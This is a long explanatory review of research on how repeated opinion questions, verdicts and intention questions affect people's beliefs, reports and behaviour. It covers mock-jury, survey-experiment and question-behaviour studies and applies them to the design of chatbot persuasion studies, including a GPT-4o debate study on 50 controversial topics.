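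An earlier analysis of the same data found that after people made a choice, they gave more weight to new evidence that agreed with it than to new evidence that contradicted it. Talluri and colleagues found that people whose choices most reduced the weight they gave to later evidence in general also tended to favour agreeing evidence the most. If the same happened to people who judged Smith innocent, both effects would have made them less likely to judge him guilty later, because all the evidence came after their first judgement and contradicted it.

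Something similar can happen with preferences. In two experiments, *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model* found that people's ratings of how strongly they preferred an option went up and down over time, and that these swings were smaller after people made a choice.

People might give contradictory evidence less weight because they perceive it less precisely, or because they perceive it well but use it less. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, by recording the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Thirty people watched twelve small discs appear one at a time in different positions and estimated the centre of the region they came from. After the sixth disc, they either chose whether that centre was left or right of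 a line, or saw a cue that gave the correct side 75% of the time.

Discs that agreed with the choice influenced the final estimate more than discs that contradicted it. Park and colleagues measured how much information about each disc's position was present in the activity of the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to process where things are. The activity contained information about both kinds of disc, with no significant difference in the amount, but people used more of the information about the agreeing discs in their final estimate.

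The evidence for equally precise perception is weak, since the recordings were less than three times as probable if there was no difference in precision as if there was one. The effect on the estimates appeared only for the first two discs after the choice, which together lasted about 0.3 seconds. It did not depend entirely on people giving their own answer, because the cue had the same effect in a weaker form. Park and colleagues suggest that people could learn to counteract the bias, since the information they neglect is still available to them. The study doesn't show whether the same is true of an argument in a conversation, which people have minutes to think over.

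### When repeated answers favour the latest evidence

In the research covered so far, answering made people cling to an earlier position. An older theory, the 1992 belief-adjustment model of psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, predicts nearly the opposite. It describes people as holding a current opinion and adjusting it as new items of information arrive. As Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, the model predicts that in short, simple tasks, people who answer after every item will be influenced most by the latest items (recency), while people who answer only once, at the end, will be influenced most by the earliest (primacy). In complex tasks such as legal cases, it predicts recency either way, because people who can't keep everything in mind adjust their opinion step by step instead.

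Step-by-step adjustment can produce a recency effect. Suppose someone starts at 50 on a scale of guilt from 0 to 100, and each side's case moves them 40% of the remaining distance towards its end of the scale. If the prosecution speaks first, they go up to 70, and the defence then brings them down to 42. If the defence speaks first, they go down to 30, and the prosecution then brings them up to 58. The side that speaks last moves them more because they are further from its end of the scale when it begins. Someone who waited and weighed the two equally strong cases together would stay at 50.

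Qiao and Lagnado tested the predictions with a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. Their 159 participants read four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence, and the researchers varied which side came first. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, while the other estimated it only after each side's complete set.

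Among people who answered after every piece, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Their verdicts differed in the same direction. Among people who answered after each complete set, the order made no significant difference. This contradicts the prediction that complex cases produce a recency effect whichever way people answer. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these people built a single story out of all the evidence, so its order mattered less.

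In a second study, 93 people rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and then read the other side's all at once. Their final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If answering many questions were enough to cause recency, it should have appeared here too. Recency seems to occur only when people rate the final pieces one at a time.

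The questions were also demanding. At each stage, participants gave a verdict and estimated how likely the new evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were not. Qiao and Lagnado used these estimates to calculate how far each person's opinion should have moved under the rules of probability. The ratings people gave after every piece of evidence mostly matched the calculation. When people read whole sets with the defence last, they ended at 50%, although their own estimates implied 63%. Frequent questions can therefore bring people's opinions closer to what their assessment of each piece implies, but the final opinion can still depend on the order.

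### Why one literature finds clinging and the other finds recency

The two sets of experiments measured distortion differently. Yearsley and Pothos presented only one side's evidence and counted how many people kept their first verdict, so they could not have found a tendency to favour the side heard last. Qiao and Lagnado compared opposite orders of two sides' evidence. Their main result shows which side gained from going last, but not whether the questions made people more reluctant to change their minds overall.

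The form of the answer probably matters as well. Someone who has gone from 10% to 45% sure of Smith's guilt must still answer "innocent" if the only alternative is "guilty", and must then defend it. On a scale, the same person could report the change and would have nothing to defend. Giving a verdict may commit people to a side, while using a scale may encourage them to treat each new item as a reason to move. This would explain why choices in Talluri and colleagues' study favoured earlier evidence and ratings in Qiao and Lagnado's study favoured later evidence. However, Qiao and Lagnado asked for a verdict along with every rating, so the form of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

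One person can also show both distortions. When the "sticky" learners that Bramley and colleagues discuss did change an answer, they tended to fit the new one to the latest test and neglect what they had learned earlier. The quantum model also allows for both, since a reset protects the current opinion but restores the force of later evidence.

Clinging flattens a belief trajectory, as in the example with Ines. Recency may instead give the latest message more influence than it would have had in an uninterrupted conversation, so the trajectory moves too much after each message. Researchers could not correct for both by adjusting every rating in the same direction.

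### From a verdict to a slider

Studies of chatbots usually ask for a number on a slider, without a justification or a reminder. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, 2019) tested whether one rating disturbs the next. Eleven people each completed about 1,000 trials in which they watched moving dots and rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that the dots were moving right rather than left. On some trials, they gave ratings after 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. On others, they gave their first rating after 1.5 seconds. If the early rating had no effect, the ratings at 1.5 seconds should have had the same distribution in both kinds of trial.

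For the group as a whole, they differed significantly only when the evidence was weakest, with 2% of the dots moving together. Only three of the eleven participants showed a significant effect individually. Participants gave their ratings with a joystick that sprang back to the centre, so their previous answer wasn't left on the scale. Each trial was over in seconds. The small effect suggests that ratings don't necessarily fix a person's opinion, but people had little reason to care about their answers in this task.

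Busemeyer and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people first had to choose between left and right. The effect was larger in that experiment, and it was significant for six of nine participants, but the choice made their later ratings less extreme. This is hard to explain as people talking themselves into a decision, and it is a reason not to assume that a verdict always strengthens the opinion behind it.

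The ratings did not settle the dispute between quantum and classical models either. The quantum model predicted them better than a basic classical model did. Busemeyer and colleagues then let the strength of the evidence vary from trial to trial in the classical model. This version did better than the quantum model when the dots were easier to read, but worse when they were harder. Busemeyer and colleagues conclude that neither model is sufficient alone. Researchers who want to know whether questions disturb beliefs can use the murder experiments without accepting the quantum account.

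Rating one thing can change how a person rates the next. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, showed people two images in succession and asked how they felt about the second. In three experiments, the feelings people reported depended on whether they had also rated the first image, even though they had not chosen anything or taken a side.

This complicates the comparison with a chat, because people express impressions throughout a chat, as Jonas did when he wrote "fair point". Without the slider, participants in Moore and colleagues' study would still write replies, and a person who argues against the chatbot four times may commit to a position just as Smith's defenders did. The slider might add little to that commitment, or it might make the commitment more exact. Comparing chats with and without the slider would measure only the slider's added effect.

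The murder case and Moore and colleagues' conversations both took about ten minutes and presented only one side. If the questions in those conversations had the same effect as the frequent verdicts about Smith, they could partly explain why half of the social media participants barely changed their ratings. But Smith's defenders began with a presumption about a fictional stranger, whereas people who discuss social media or their own jobs may have held their opinions for years. The evidence about Smith also stayed the same whatever people answered, while a chatbot adapts its next message to their replies.

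Perini, Gronchi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Zeno effect in decision-making*, tested whether hiding people's earlier answers avoids the problem. The 3,241 participants read about a hypothetical person, received three pairs of clues and gave a judgement after each pair. The study varied whether participants gave their judgements one straight after another or waited 30 minutes between them, and whether they could see their earlier answers.

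People's judgements became less consistent only when they waited 30 minutes and could not see their earlier answers. When they could see those answers, they stayed consistent despite the wait, which suggests that memory matters and not only the passage of time. Hiding the answers did not reduce consistency when the questions followed immediately, presumably because people still remembered what they had said. Perini and colleagues measured consistency, so the result does not show which judgements were closer to what people privately thought.

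Chatbot studies that ask for a rating after every message are much closer to the immediate condition than to the 30-minute one, so resetting the slider to a neutral position would probably not be enough. Asking less often should help more, because participants have fewer earlier answers to stay consistent with and more time to forget them. The pre/post design, which asks once before the conversation and once after, is the least intrusive schedule that still measures a change. Survey experiments have found that the first question usually distorts the results only slightly.

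## Asking once before a persuasive message

Political scientists have studied how asking for people's opinions before a persuasive message affects the results. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show the message to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then ask everyone for their opinion. This post-only design needs no earlier question, because random assignment makes the groups' starting opinions similar on average. Researchers can add an earlier question for some participants and compare the message's apparent effect with and without it.

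Many researchers had avoided asking for people's opinions before a message because they feared consistency pressure. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this concern in six studies, two with students and four with members of online survey panels. They randomly assigned people either to a post-only design, which asked for their opinion only after the message, or to a design that measured it more than once. Some of the repeated designs were pre/post, with one measurement before the message and one after. Others were within-subject designs, in which each person received both versions of a message and answered after each.

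One study used the within-subject design to repeat a classic experiment on wording. People used a three-point scale to rate their support for government spending described as either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed the data from the 453 people who had answered both versions. In their first answers alone, which amount to a post-only experiment, the word "welfare" lowered support by 0.289 points. Using both answers gave almost the same effect, 0.278 points, but the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance) fell from 0.070 to 0.033. Researchers would need four times as many people to halve the standard error through recruitment alone.

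Across the six studies, Clifford and colleagues found no significant difference between the designs' effects. They calculated that a post-only study needs about 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, while a study that also asks beforehand needs only 200 to 600. It needs fewer people because opinions before a message predict opinions after it well. If the two correlate at 0.8, the first answers account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the final ones. Only the remaining 36% can obscure the effect, so 360 people give the same statistical power as 1,000 in a post-only study.

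### Effects that shrink by a fifth

Clifford and colleagues recommended asking more than once "whenever possible", and many researchers followed their advice. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler then tested this advice on a much larger scale in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025). In the summer of 2024, 13,163 American adults from three survey panels each took part in six experiments, four of them from the earlier study. For each person, two experiments chosen at random were post-only, and the other four included an extra question.

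Three of the experiments compared groups that read different things:

- Some people learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget.
- Some learned that Democrats tend to favour importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tend to oppose it. The effect here is how much this widened the gap between the parties.
- People read either favourable or unfavourable information about genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

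The other three compared wordings. One asked about either "assistance to the poor" or "welfare", another about affirmative action for either women or racial minorities, and the third about an opioid treatment clinic either two miles or a quarter of a mile from the person's home.

The table gives each effect in points on a scale from 0 to 100, first for people who answered once and then for people who answered twice:

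| Experiment | AmeriSpeak panel | Prolific panel | Lucid panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.1 → 6.8 | 6.3 → 5.6 |
| Drug imports | 12.5 → 5.5 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 11.0 → 7.7 |
| GMOs | 16.2 → 12.9 | 18.0 → 16.2 | 14.4 → 12.4 |
| Poverty spending | 20.2 → 15.9 | 16.5 → 11.0 | 16.9 → 13.5 |
| Affirmative action | 9.5 → 7.9 | 9.4 → 5.3 | 9.4 → 7.9 |
| Opioid clinic | 11.3 → 10.1 | 7.1 → 12.6 | 4.7 → 5.0 |

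The effect was smaller when the extra question was asked in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Only five of these reductions were statistically significant individually, but together they averaged 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. In the three experiments with a pre/post design, the effect shrank in every panel, by an average of 21%. The large increase for the opioid clinic on Prolific was also significant, and nobody has explained it.

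This contradicts the earlier finding that asking beforehand leaves effects unchanged, but the earlier studies were probably too small to detect the difference. A fifth of the 0.289-point effect of "welfare" is 0.058 points, which is less than the standard error of the post-only estimate. Liu and Zhang simulated a disturbance in the same data by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had heard "welfare" first. This lowered the combined estimate by 0.10 points, more than a third, but the usual statistical test did not detect it.

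The two teams agree that the extra question makes estimates more precise. Jordan and colleagues found that, with samples of equal size, it typically cut the standard error by about half, or by 41% in the pre/post experiments. They therefore still recommend it for most purposes. Post-only estimates are right on average, but a single one may be far off. In their simulations of an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, estimates from post-only studies of about 400 people were off by an average of 0.079, and the studies detected an effect 52% of the time. With the extra question, the average error was 0.052 and the detection rate was 89%, even though the estimates were a fifth too low on average.

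Larger samples reduce random error but not the 20% shortfall. At about 1,600 people, the two designs came equally close to the true value. Jordan and colleagues therefore make an exception for researchers who need the exact size of an effect, expect it to be large and can recruit many people. They make a second exception for very sensitive topics, where repeating a question could increase the pressure to give an acceptable answer, or distress people and make them drop out. This exception is a precaution, since none of their experiments covered such a topic. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends repeated questions in "many" applications, where the earlier version said "most".

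### Distance, practice and memory

Researchers usually place the two questions as far apart as they can, hoping that people will forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the distance from zero to about 20 items. More distance didn't help, and each additional item went with an effect smaller by about 1.4% of the average. Even this decrease may be misleading, because people with a long gap had also seen other repeated questions, which could have changed how they answered. Most people finished the survey in five to ten minutes, about as long as the chatbot conversations in Moore and colleagues' study, so we can't conclude much from the result about gaps of hours or days.

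Experience with surveys made no clear difference either. AmeriSpeak recruits its members by random sampling, and half had taken no more than two surveys in the previous month. Moore and colleagues also recruited people on Prolific, who had typically taken 30 or more. The extra question reduced effects by similar amounts among the more and less experienced members of each panel.

Memory may matter more. After the pre/post experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their support had changed since the first question. Among those whose answers had changed, half said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. The message's effect was 54% smaller than in the post-only design among people who described their own change correctly, but only 2% smaller among those who did not.

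That looks like consistency pressure among people who remember their first answer, but selection could produce the same pattern. The comparison counted people as correct if they gave the same answer twice and said so, and as incorrect if the message changed their answer without their noticing. The "correct" group would therefore contain fewer of the people whom the message had persuaded. Jordan and colleagues raise this problem and call the result suggestive.

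### When the disturbance cancels out

An estimated effect can be right even when every answer behind it is wrong. In an invented experiment, two groups start with an average rating of 40 for the rush-hour charge. One group reads arguments for the charge and the other reads about something else, while favourable news coverage raises support a little in both. If nobody answered a question beforehand, the groups would finish at 60 and 45, so the arguments have an effect of 15 points. Now suppose that the earlier question makes people move less:

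| | Read arguments | Read something else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier question | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Question lowers movement by 3 in both groups | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| Question lowers movement by 3 only among those who read arguments | 57 | 45 | 12 |

When the question lowers both averages by three points, subtracting one from the other removes the error. When it affects only the people who read arguments, the error stays in the difference, and the effect appears a fifth smaller than it is. In general,

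measured effect = true effect + a − b

where a is the amount by which the question changes the average final answer of the people who read arguments, and b is the same amount for everyone else. The effect is unbiased whenever a equals b, however large both are.

Liu and Zhang prove a similar result for within-subject designs. Answering about "welfare" first may change what people then say about "assistance to the poor", and vice versa. Combining both answers still gives the right effect if these two influences are equal on average, even if they vary from person to person. If the averages differ, the estimate is off by half the difference. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, state the broader requirement that errors in measuring an outcome must not depend on which group a person is in.

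Liu and Zhang suggest that asking everyone the same question before any message may disturb both groups equally, since the groups have had identical experiences up to that point. The pre/post experiments are evidence against relying on this, because the effects shrank in all nine comparisons. They would not have shrunk if the first question had disturbed both groups equally.

Consistency pressure would explain why the disturbance is unequal, because it only affects people who have moved away from their first answer. Suppose everyone's final report is pulled 30% of the way back to their first answer, as in the example with Ines. The group that read arguments then reports 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 instead of 60, while the other group reports 43.5 instead of 45. The difference between the groups falls by 30%, from 15 to 10.5. A pull of 20% would reproduce the average reduction that Jordan and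 colleagues found.

A question that made people's beliefs move a fifth less would do the same. The surveys can't show whether a question changed people's beliefs or only their reports of them, because the outcome they measure is also an answer to a question. Trials of questions about behaviour can avoid this problem by recording what people do.

Repeated questions can also increase the measured effect, as McDonald and Hanmer (2025) found in two survey experiments reported in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*. They tested whether repeated questions anchor people to their earlier opinions or give them an opportunity to revise them, and the larger effects fit the second idea. The reduction of a fifth is therefore an average for one set of experiments, and researchers can't safely use it to correct the results of others.

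The direction of a measured effect is usually more reliable than its size. Liu and Zhang examined eight papers with within-subject experiments and estimated how much the first answer's influence differed between the two orders. The difference averaged 35% of the measured effect. It would have had to average 117% for the effects to lose statistical significance.

### From a difference between groups to a trajectory

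These results support asking once before and once after a conversation when comparing groups. If people who talked to a persuasive chatbot finish 8 points above people who talked about pets, the chatbot probably persuaded them, and the effect may have been nearer 10 points if they hadn't been asked beforehand.

Even this involves some extrapolation, because nobody in the surveys had a conversation. People read a short text or a differently worded question, and their first answer could not change what they read next. In a chat, someone who has just rated their opinion may argue for it more firmly, and the chatbot will respond to that. Moore and colleagues could not omit the first rating, because they used it to decide which side the chatbot took. To test the effect of that rating, researchers would have to assign the chatbot's side at random.

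Asking questions during the conversation creates another difficulty. When people give a rating before the first message, the groups still hold similar opinions. By the second turn, one group has heard arguments and answers differently, so the pressure to stay consistent with earlier answers pulls the groups towards different numbers. The murder-case experiment suggests that frequent questions may also have effects that a single early one does not.

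A control group that answers the same questions may not remove the distortion. In the example of report disturbance, Ines's reports lagged behind her belief. Suppose her twin talks about pets, stays at 20 and reports 20 every time. After the first turn, their reports differ by 10.5 points, although their beliefs differ by 15. Subtracting the twin's reports doesn't remove Ines's lag, because the twin's reports have no lag.

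A person's trajectory also depends on their level of belief at each turn, which a difference between groups does not reveal. If every report is three points too low, the comparison is unaffected, but someone whose belief has risen to 51 is recorded at 48, on the wrong side of the midpoint. Individual answers also fluctuate. According to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), researchers have found for at least 75 years that about a quarter of people answer differently when asked the same question twice, even if nothing relevant has changed and they don't remember the first time. Averaging over many people removes most of this fluctuation, but it also hides whether each person changed their mind gradually or all at once.

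## Asking people what they intend to do

Asking people whether they intend to do something can change whether they do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In the first demonstration, in 1980, Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable. Later, 31% of them reported doing it, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016, *The question-behaviour effect*).

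Sherman relied on people's own reports. Many later researchers have observed the behaviour itself, so they can detect effects that go beyond report disturbance.

### A questionnaire and two bowls of snacks

In *Why does asking questions change health behaviours?* (2013), Wood, Conner and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students and staff at an English university to three groups. One group answered nine questions about eating healthy food in the next few weeks: three about whether they would regret not doing it, three about whether they intended to, and three about whether it would be good or worthwhile. The second group answered similar questions about using the internet, and the third spent a minute finding hidden words in a grid of letters.

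Everyone then judged 160 words as good or bad, as quickly as they could. Most of the words had nothing to do with food, but ten named healthy foods, such as broccoli, and ten named unhealthy ones, such as cake. They next took an unrelated test with the names of colours, which the researchers included to make people less suspicious. On the way out, participants walked through a room with a bowl of fruit and a bowl of chocolate bars and could help themselves as a thank-you. Nobody watched them choose, but the experimenter counted what was left after each person had gone.

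Fruit made up an average of 38% of what people took if they had answered the questions about healthy eating, and 24% if they had not. The difference is about 0.37 standard deviations and only just statistically significant. The researchers also had to leave out 24 people who took nothing.

### Why the average shrank

The meta-analysis *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of the question-behaviour effect, with 54,985 participants, and found an average standardized mean difference of 0.24. If half the people in a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 61%. The average was similar whether researchers observed the behaviour (0.25) or asked people about it afterwards (0.19), so the effect isn't just a change in what people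 report.

Other reviews found much smaller effects. *The question–behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015) found an average effect of 0.09 across 33 comparisons in randomized health trials. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) added ten newer trials to that review, including several large ones, and the average fell to 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). An effect of 0.06 would raise the share of people who do the behavior from 50% to about 53%.

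Part of the gap comes from which studies each review included. Rodrigues and colleagues, whose estimate was smaller, accepted only randomized trials of health-related behaviour, such as exercise, drinking and cancer screening. Wood and colleagues also covered shopping and other behaviour. In a commentary comparing the two reviews, three members of the Rodrigues team (Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta, 2016) pointed out that Wood and colleagues had included studies without random assignment and had not formally assessed the quality of the studies they included.

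They also sorted the studies from their own review into the categories that the larger review had used:

| Type of behaviour | Larger review | Smaller review |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Helping others, such as giving blood | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Risky behaviour | −0.05 | 0.004 |

The three types rank in the same order in both reviews, so the mix of behaviours explains some of the gap. But even for health behaviour alone, one average is twice the other. Differences in random assignment can't explain all of the rest. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) included only studies with random assignment, 104 in all, and its average was equivalent to 0.28. But it also included studies of shopping and studies that counted a stated intention as behaviour.

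The quality of the studies matters too. Wilding and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the review that found 0.24, analysed 94 tests and found an average of 0.14. They then compared different kinds of study:

| Smaller effects | Average | Larger effects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized controlled trials | 0.07 | Other controlled studies | 0.20 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.07 | Unclear or high risk of bias | 0.20 |
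| Everyone assigned to a group | 0.08 | Only people who completed the measures | 0.42 |
| Online | 0.05 | In a laboratory | 0.33 |
| Medical patients | 0.08 | Students | 0.27 |
| Unhealthy behaviour | −0.07 | Healthy behaviour | 0.17 |

Risk of bias refers to flaws in a study that could distort its result, such as letting participants know which group they are in or losing track of many of them. The third row shows how much one such flaw can matter by comparing two analyses of the same seven studies. Suppose researchers post a questionnaire about cancer screening to half the people on a list. Those who return it are probably people who would attend screening anyway, so comparing only them with everyone who received no questionnaire greatly exaggerates the effect of the questions.

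Rodrigues and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with a lower and a higher risk of bias (0.10 and 0.07), but they had split their trials at the middle score. Wilding and colleagues counted a study as low-risk only if it did well on all six criteria. Miles and colleagues rated the snack experiment the weakest of the ten trials they added, giving it 12 out of 14 points for risk of bias.

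Publication bias inflates the averages further. Researchers often compare people who do and don't answer a question as an addition to a larger study, and they may never report the comparison if it shows no difference. All of these reviews except Spangenberg and colleagues', which also included unpublished work, report tests that found signs of missing studies. Correcting for this statistically lowered Wood and colleagues' average from 0.24 to 0.15 and Wilding and colleagues' from 0.14 to 0.08.

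A stronger safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. Only one trial in the 2015 health review had been preregistered, but Miles and colleagues could analyse six. Together these had 59,053 participants and an average effect of −0.02, while the 37 trials without preregistration averaged 0.09. Two thirds of the participants in the preregistered trials came from one British trial of letters about bowel cancer screening, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on other behaviour. Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real but small and inconsistent, though they accept that publication bias could have produced it.

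The average was 0.14 among students and 0.05 among other people, although chance could explain that difference. In trials that asked only about thoughts and attitudes, the average was 0.07. These trials are the closest to a study that asks about beliefs, because they did not make people go over their past behaviour.

Even a well-run trial may measure more than the effect of the question. A 2008 trial with blood donors found that a questionnaire increased donations, but two later trials did not. Rodrigues and colleagues note that the first trial's researchers also sent reminders and thank-you notes, and 82% of people returned the questionnaire. In the later trials, which used no reminders, between about 50% and 65% did. Perhaps the reminders brought people back to give blood. Wilding and colleagues also point out that the first trial involved experienced donors, while one of the later ones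 involved new donors.

### How a question might work

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the question-behaviour effect, with different implications for a study that interrupts a chat to ask about a belief. The meta-analyses test these mechanisms only indirectly, by comparing studies that also differ in many other ways. Wood and colleagues rated each study on features such as how uncomfortable its participants would feel if they broke their word, then checked whether higher ratings went with larger effects. Spangenberg and colleagues listed what each mechanism predicts and counted how many predictions came true.

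**Easier access to one's attitude.** A question about healthy eating may bring to mind what a person already thinks of it, giving that attitude more influence on their next choice. If so, the question should increase healthy eating among people who like the idea and reduce it among people who dislike it. The snack experiment tested this explanation with the word task. On average, people who had answered questions about healthy eating judged healthy foods 28 milliseconds faster than unhealthy ones, while people who had not were 45 milliseconds slower for healthy foods. Those who were relatively quick to judge healthy foods also took a larger share of fruit, though the correlation was only 0.20. Wood and colleagues concluded that easier access explained the effect of the questions on snack choice. But they did not manipulate how quickly people judged the words, and someone who loves apples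 may both recognise the word faster and pick the apple.

Across the 116 tests, effects were slightly larger where more people had answered the questions and were likely to have a favourable attitude. This pattern explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies and disappeared when the researchers took other features into account. Only two of the eight predictions that Spangenberg and colleagues derived from attitude-based theories came true.

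If this mechanism operates in a chat, giving a rating would remind Ines of her opposition to the rush-hour charge just before she reads the chatbot's next message, making her harder to persuade. This would be belief disturbance, and it should be strongest in people who already hold a firm view. But the conversation already keeps the charge on her mind. In the snack experiment, the control groups had been thinking about the internet or looking for words, so the questions about food made a much bigger difference to what participants had in mind than a rating would in a chat.

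**Discomfort at inconsistency.** When people say they will do something admirable, they may notice that they have often failed to do it, feel uncomfortable, and act on their answer to relieve the discomfort. This explanation applies cognitive dissonance theory and predicts larger effects for socially desirable behaviour. The reviews disagree about it. Spangenberg and colleagues found the most support for theories of this kind, with seven of twelve predictions confirmed. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for more desirable behaviour, but not the expected relation with rated discomfort. Questions also affected shopping more than helping others, although few people feel guilty about not buying something.

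Wilding and colleagues describe a more direct test, based on the idea that people feel less discomfort about an answer if someone paid them for it. Among unpaid people who returned a questionnaire about bowel screening, 97.8% also returned the screening kit, compared with 94.3% among those offered £5 for the questionnaire and 94.5% among those who had received questions on another subject. The payment could have attracted less willing people, but the paid and unpaid groups gave similar answers about screening on average.

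A belief about road charges involves no broken promises, so any discomfort in a chat would have to come from something else. Ines might dislike contradicting the 20 she gave a minute ago, and this consistency pressure would hold her rating down. Or she might be embarrassed to record an opinion that the chatbot has just called selfish, which would push her rating up. In either case, her belief might follow her rating or stay where it was.

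**Mental simulation.** To predict whether they will go to the gym, people may picture themselves going, and that picture may guide them when they have the chance to go. The effect should therefore be larger for behaviour that is easy to picture. Wood and colleagues judged ease of picturing by how well the question's wording fitted people's likely attitude, but found that a better fit went with smaller effects. Asking people to predict their behaviour had a larger effect (0.29) than asking what they intended (0.12), which could mean that predictions prompt more imagining. But all the studies of intentions were done outside the laboratory, and most measured behaviour much later, which might also explain the difference.

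People can agree or disagree that social media are making people stupid without picturing themselves doing anything. Picturing themselves acting could matter more for Moore and colleagues' personal claims, such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." Someone who imagines the new job each time they answer might find it more appealing, whatever the chatbot says.

Another possible explanation is **ease of processing**. Having answered a question once, people may find it easier to think the same thing again and mistake that ease for a real inclination. A closer match between the question and the later choice should then produce a larger effect, but neither Wood and colleagues nor Spangenberg and colleagues found that it made a difference. Spangenberg and colleagues did find larger effects for unfamiliar behaviour, which fits the theory, but only two of the theory's seven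 predictions held.

This mechanism would be most likely to operate in chat studies, because they repeat the same question with the same slider every minute or two. A familiar answer could start to feel like the right one. People answer faster as they get used to a question, but this alone does not show that the ease changes their answers.

More than one mechanism may be at work, and they can have opposing effects. Spangenberg and colleagues also found some support for a fifth explanation, that a question creates an intention people then feel motivated to carry out. This hardly applies to questions about beliefs in a chat, because they don't ask for any action.

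### Weeks later and minutes later

The tests in Wood and colleagues' review measured behaviour an average of 40 days after the question. A few trials followed people for a year. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the 2008 questionnaire for blood donors still had an effect of 0.08 after twelve months, while the other year-long trials found no effect. The effects of a question can last, but they usually seem to fade.

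The effect may not be larger in a chat, even though the next measurement comes within minutes. In Wood and colleagues' review, the effect averaged 0.38 in laboratory studies, which usually measured behaviour straight after the question, and 0.17 in studies elsewhere. But laboratory studies also relied heavily on students, who may have felt that the experimenter expected them to keep their word. When Wood and colleagues analysed these features together, setting and delay no longer made a clear difference. Participants in chat studies usually take part online, where Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.05, from six tests.

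The trials measured what people did, so none of these figures shows how much a question changes a person's belief during a conversation. Going to a screening appointment takes time and effort, so a question might change what a person thinks of screening without getting them to the clinic. Reporting a changed opinion on a slider takes almost no effort. Most of the trials also used one questionnaire, whereas Moore and colleagues' standard sessions included six ratings. Rodrigues and colleagues found five trials that compared more intensive questioning with less. The average difference was 0.02, but the confidence interval ran from −0.28 to 0.33, so more questions could have had a moderate effect in either direction. The murder-case experiments are closer to a chat because people gave repeated verdicts as they read.

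The average effect can also be small when the effects on individuals are larger. Wilding and colleagues cite research in which questions made people with negative attitudes less likely to act and people with positive attitudes more likely to. In a chat study, giving a rating might make both supporters and opponents of the rush-hour charge hold on to their opinions. If the chatbot argued against each person's opinion, the two groups' average rating could be the same with or without the questions, even though the questions had made everyone's opinion change less.

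## Reading changes of mind from the chat text: a study of 50 controversial topics

A question in the middle of a chat may change the rest of it, so some researchers read people's messages instead. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected ratings before and after a debate with a chatbot and used a language model to look for changes of position during the debate. The results seem to conflict, because people who debated the chatbot reported hardly more change than people who only read a counter-argument, yet the language model found frequent changes of position in the chats.

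The researchers recruited 266 American adults through Prolific and gave each of them one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 9, rated their confidence and wrote down their reasons. The software then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the opposite side. There were three groups:

- People in the control group read a short statement in which GPT-4o gave its position and two or three arguments. They could search the web, and they had to reflect for at least ten minutes and write a note.
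- People in the standard group debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes and sent at least five messages.
- People in the personalized group did the same, but GPT-4o also received a short portrait of them, along with their initial position, reasons and confidence.

Everyone then gave a rating, a confidence level and written reasons again. Jiang and colleagues excluded people who had written very little or left answers incomplete. They report that 259 people remained, but their group sizes of 83, 84 and 82 add up to 249. Their statistical models compare the groups in pairs and use 167, 165 and 166 people, which matches the group sizes, so 259 is probably a slip.

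### What people reported

Jiang and colleagues converted the nine-point ratings to a five-point scale before calculating how much each person's rating had changed, so the largest possible change was 4.

| Group | People | Average change | Difference from control, adjusted for topic (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83 | 0.747 | |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.869 | 0.122 (−0.219 to 0.464) |
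| Personalized chatbot | 82 | 0.927 | 0.179 (−0.186 to 0.544) |

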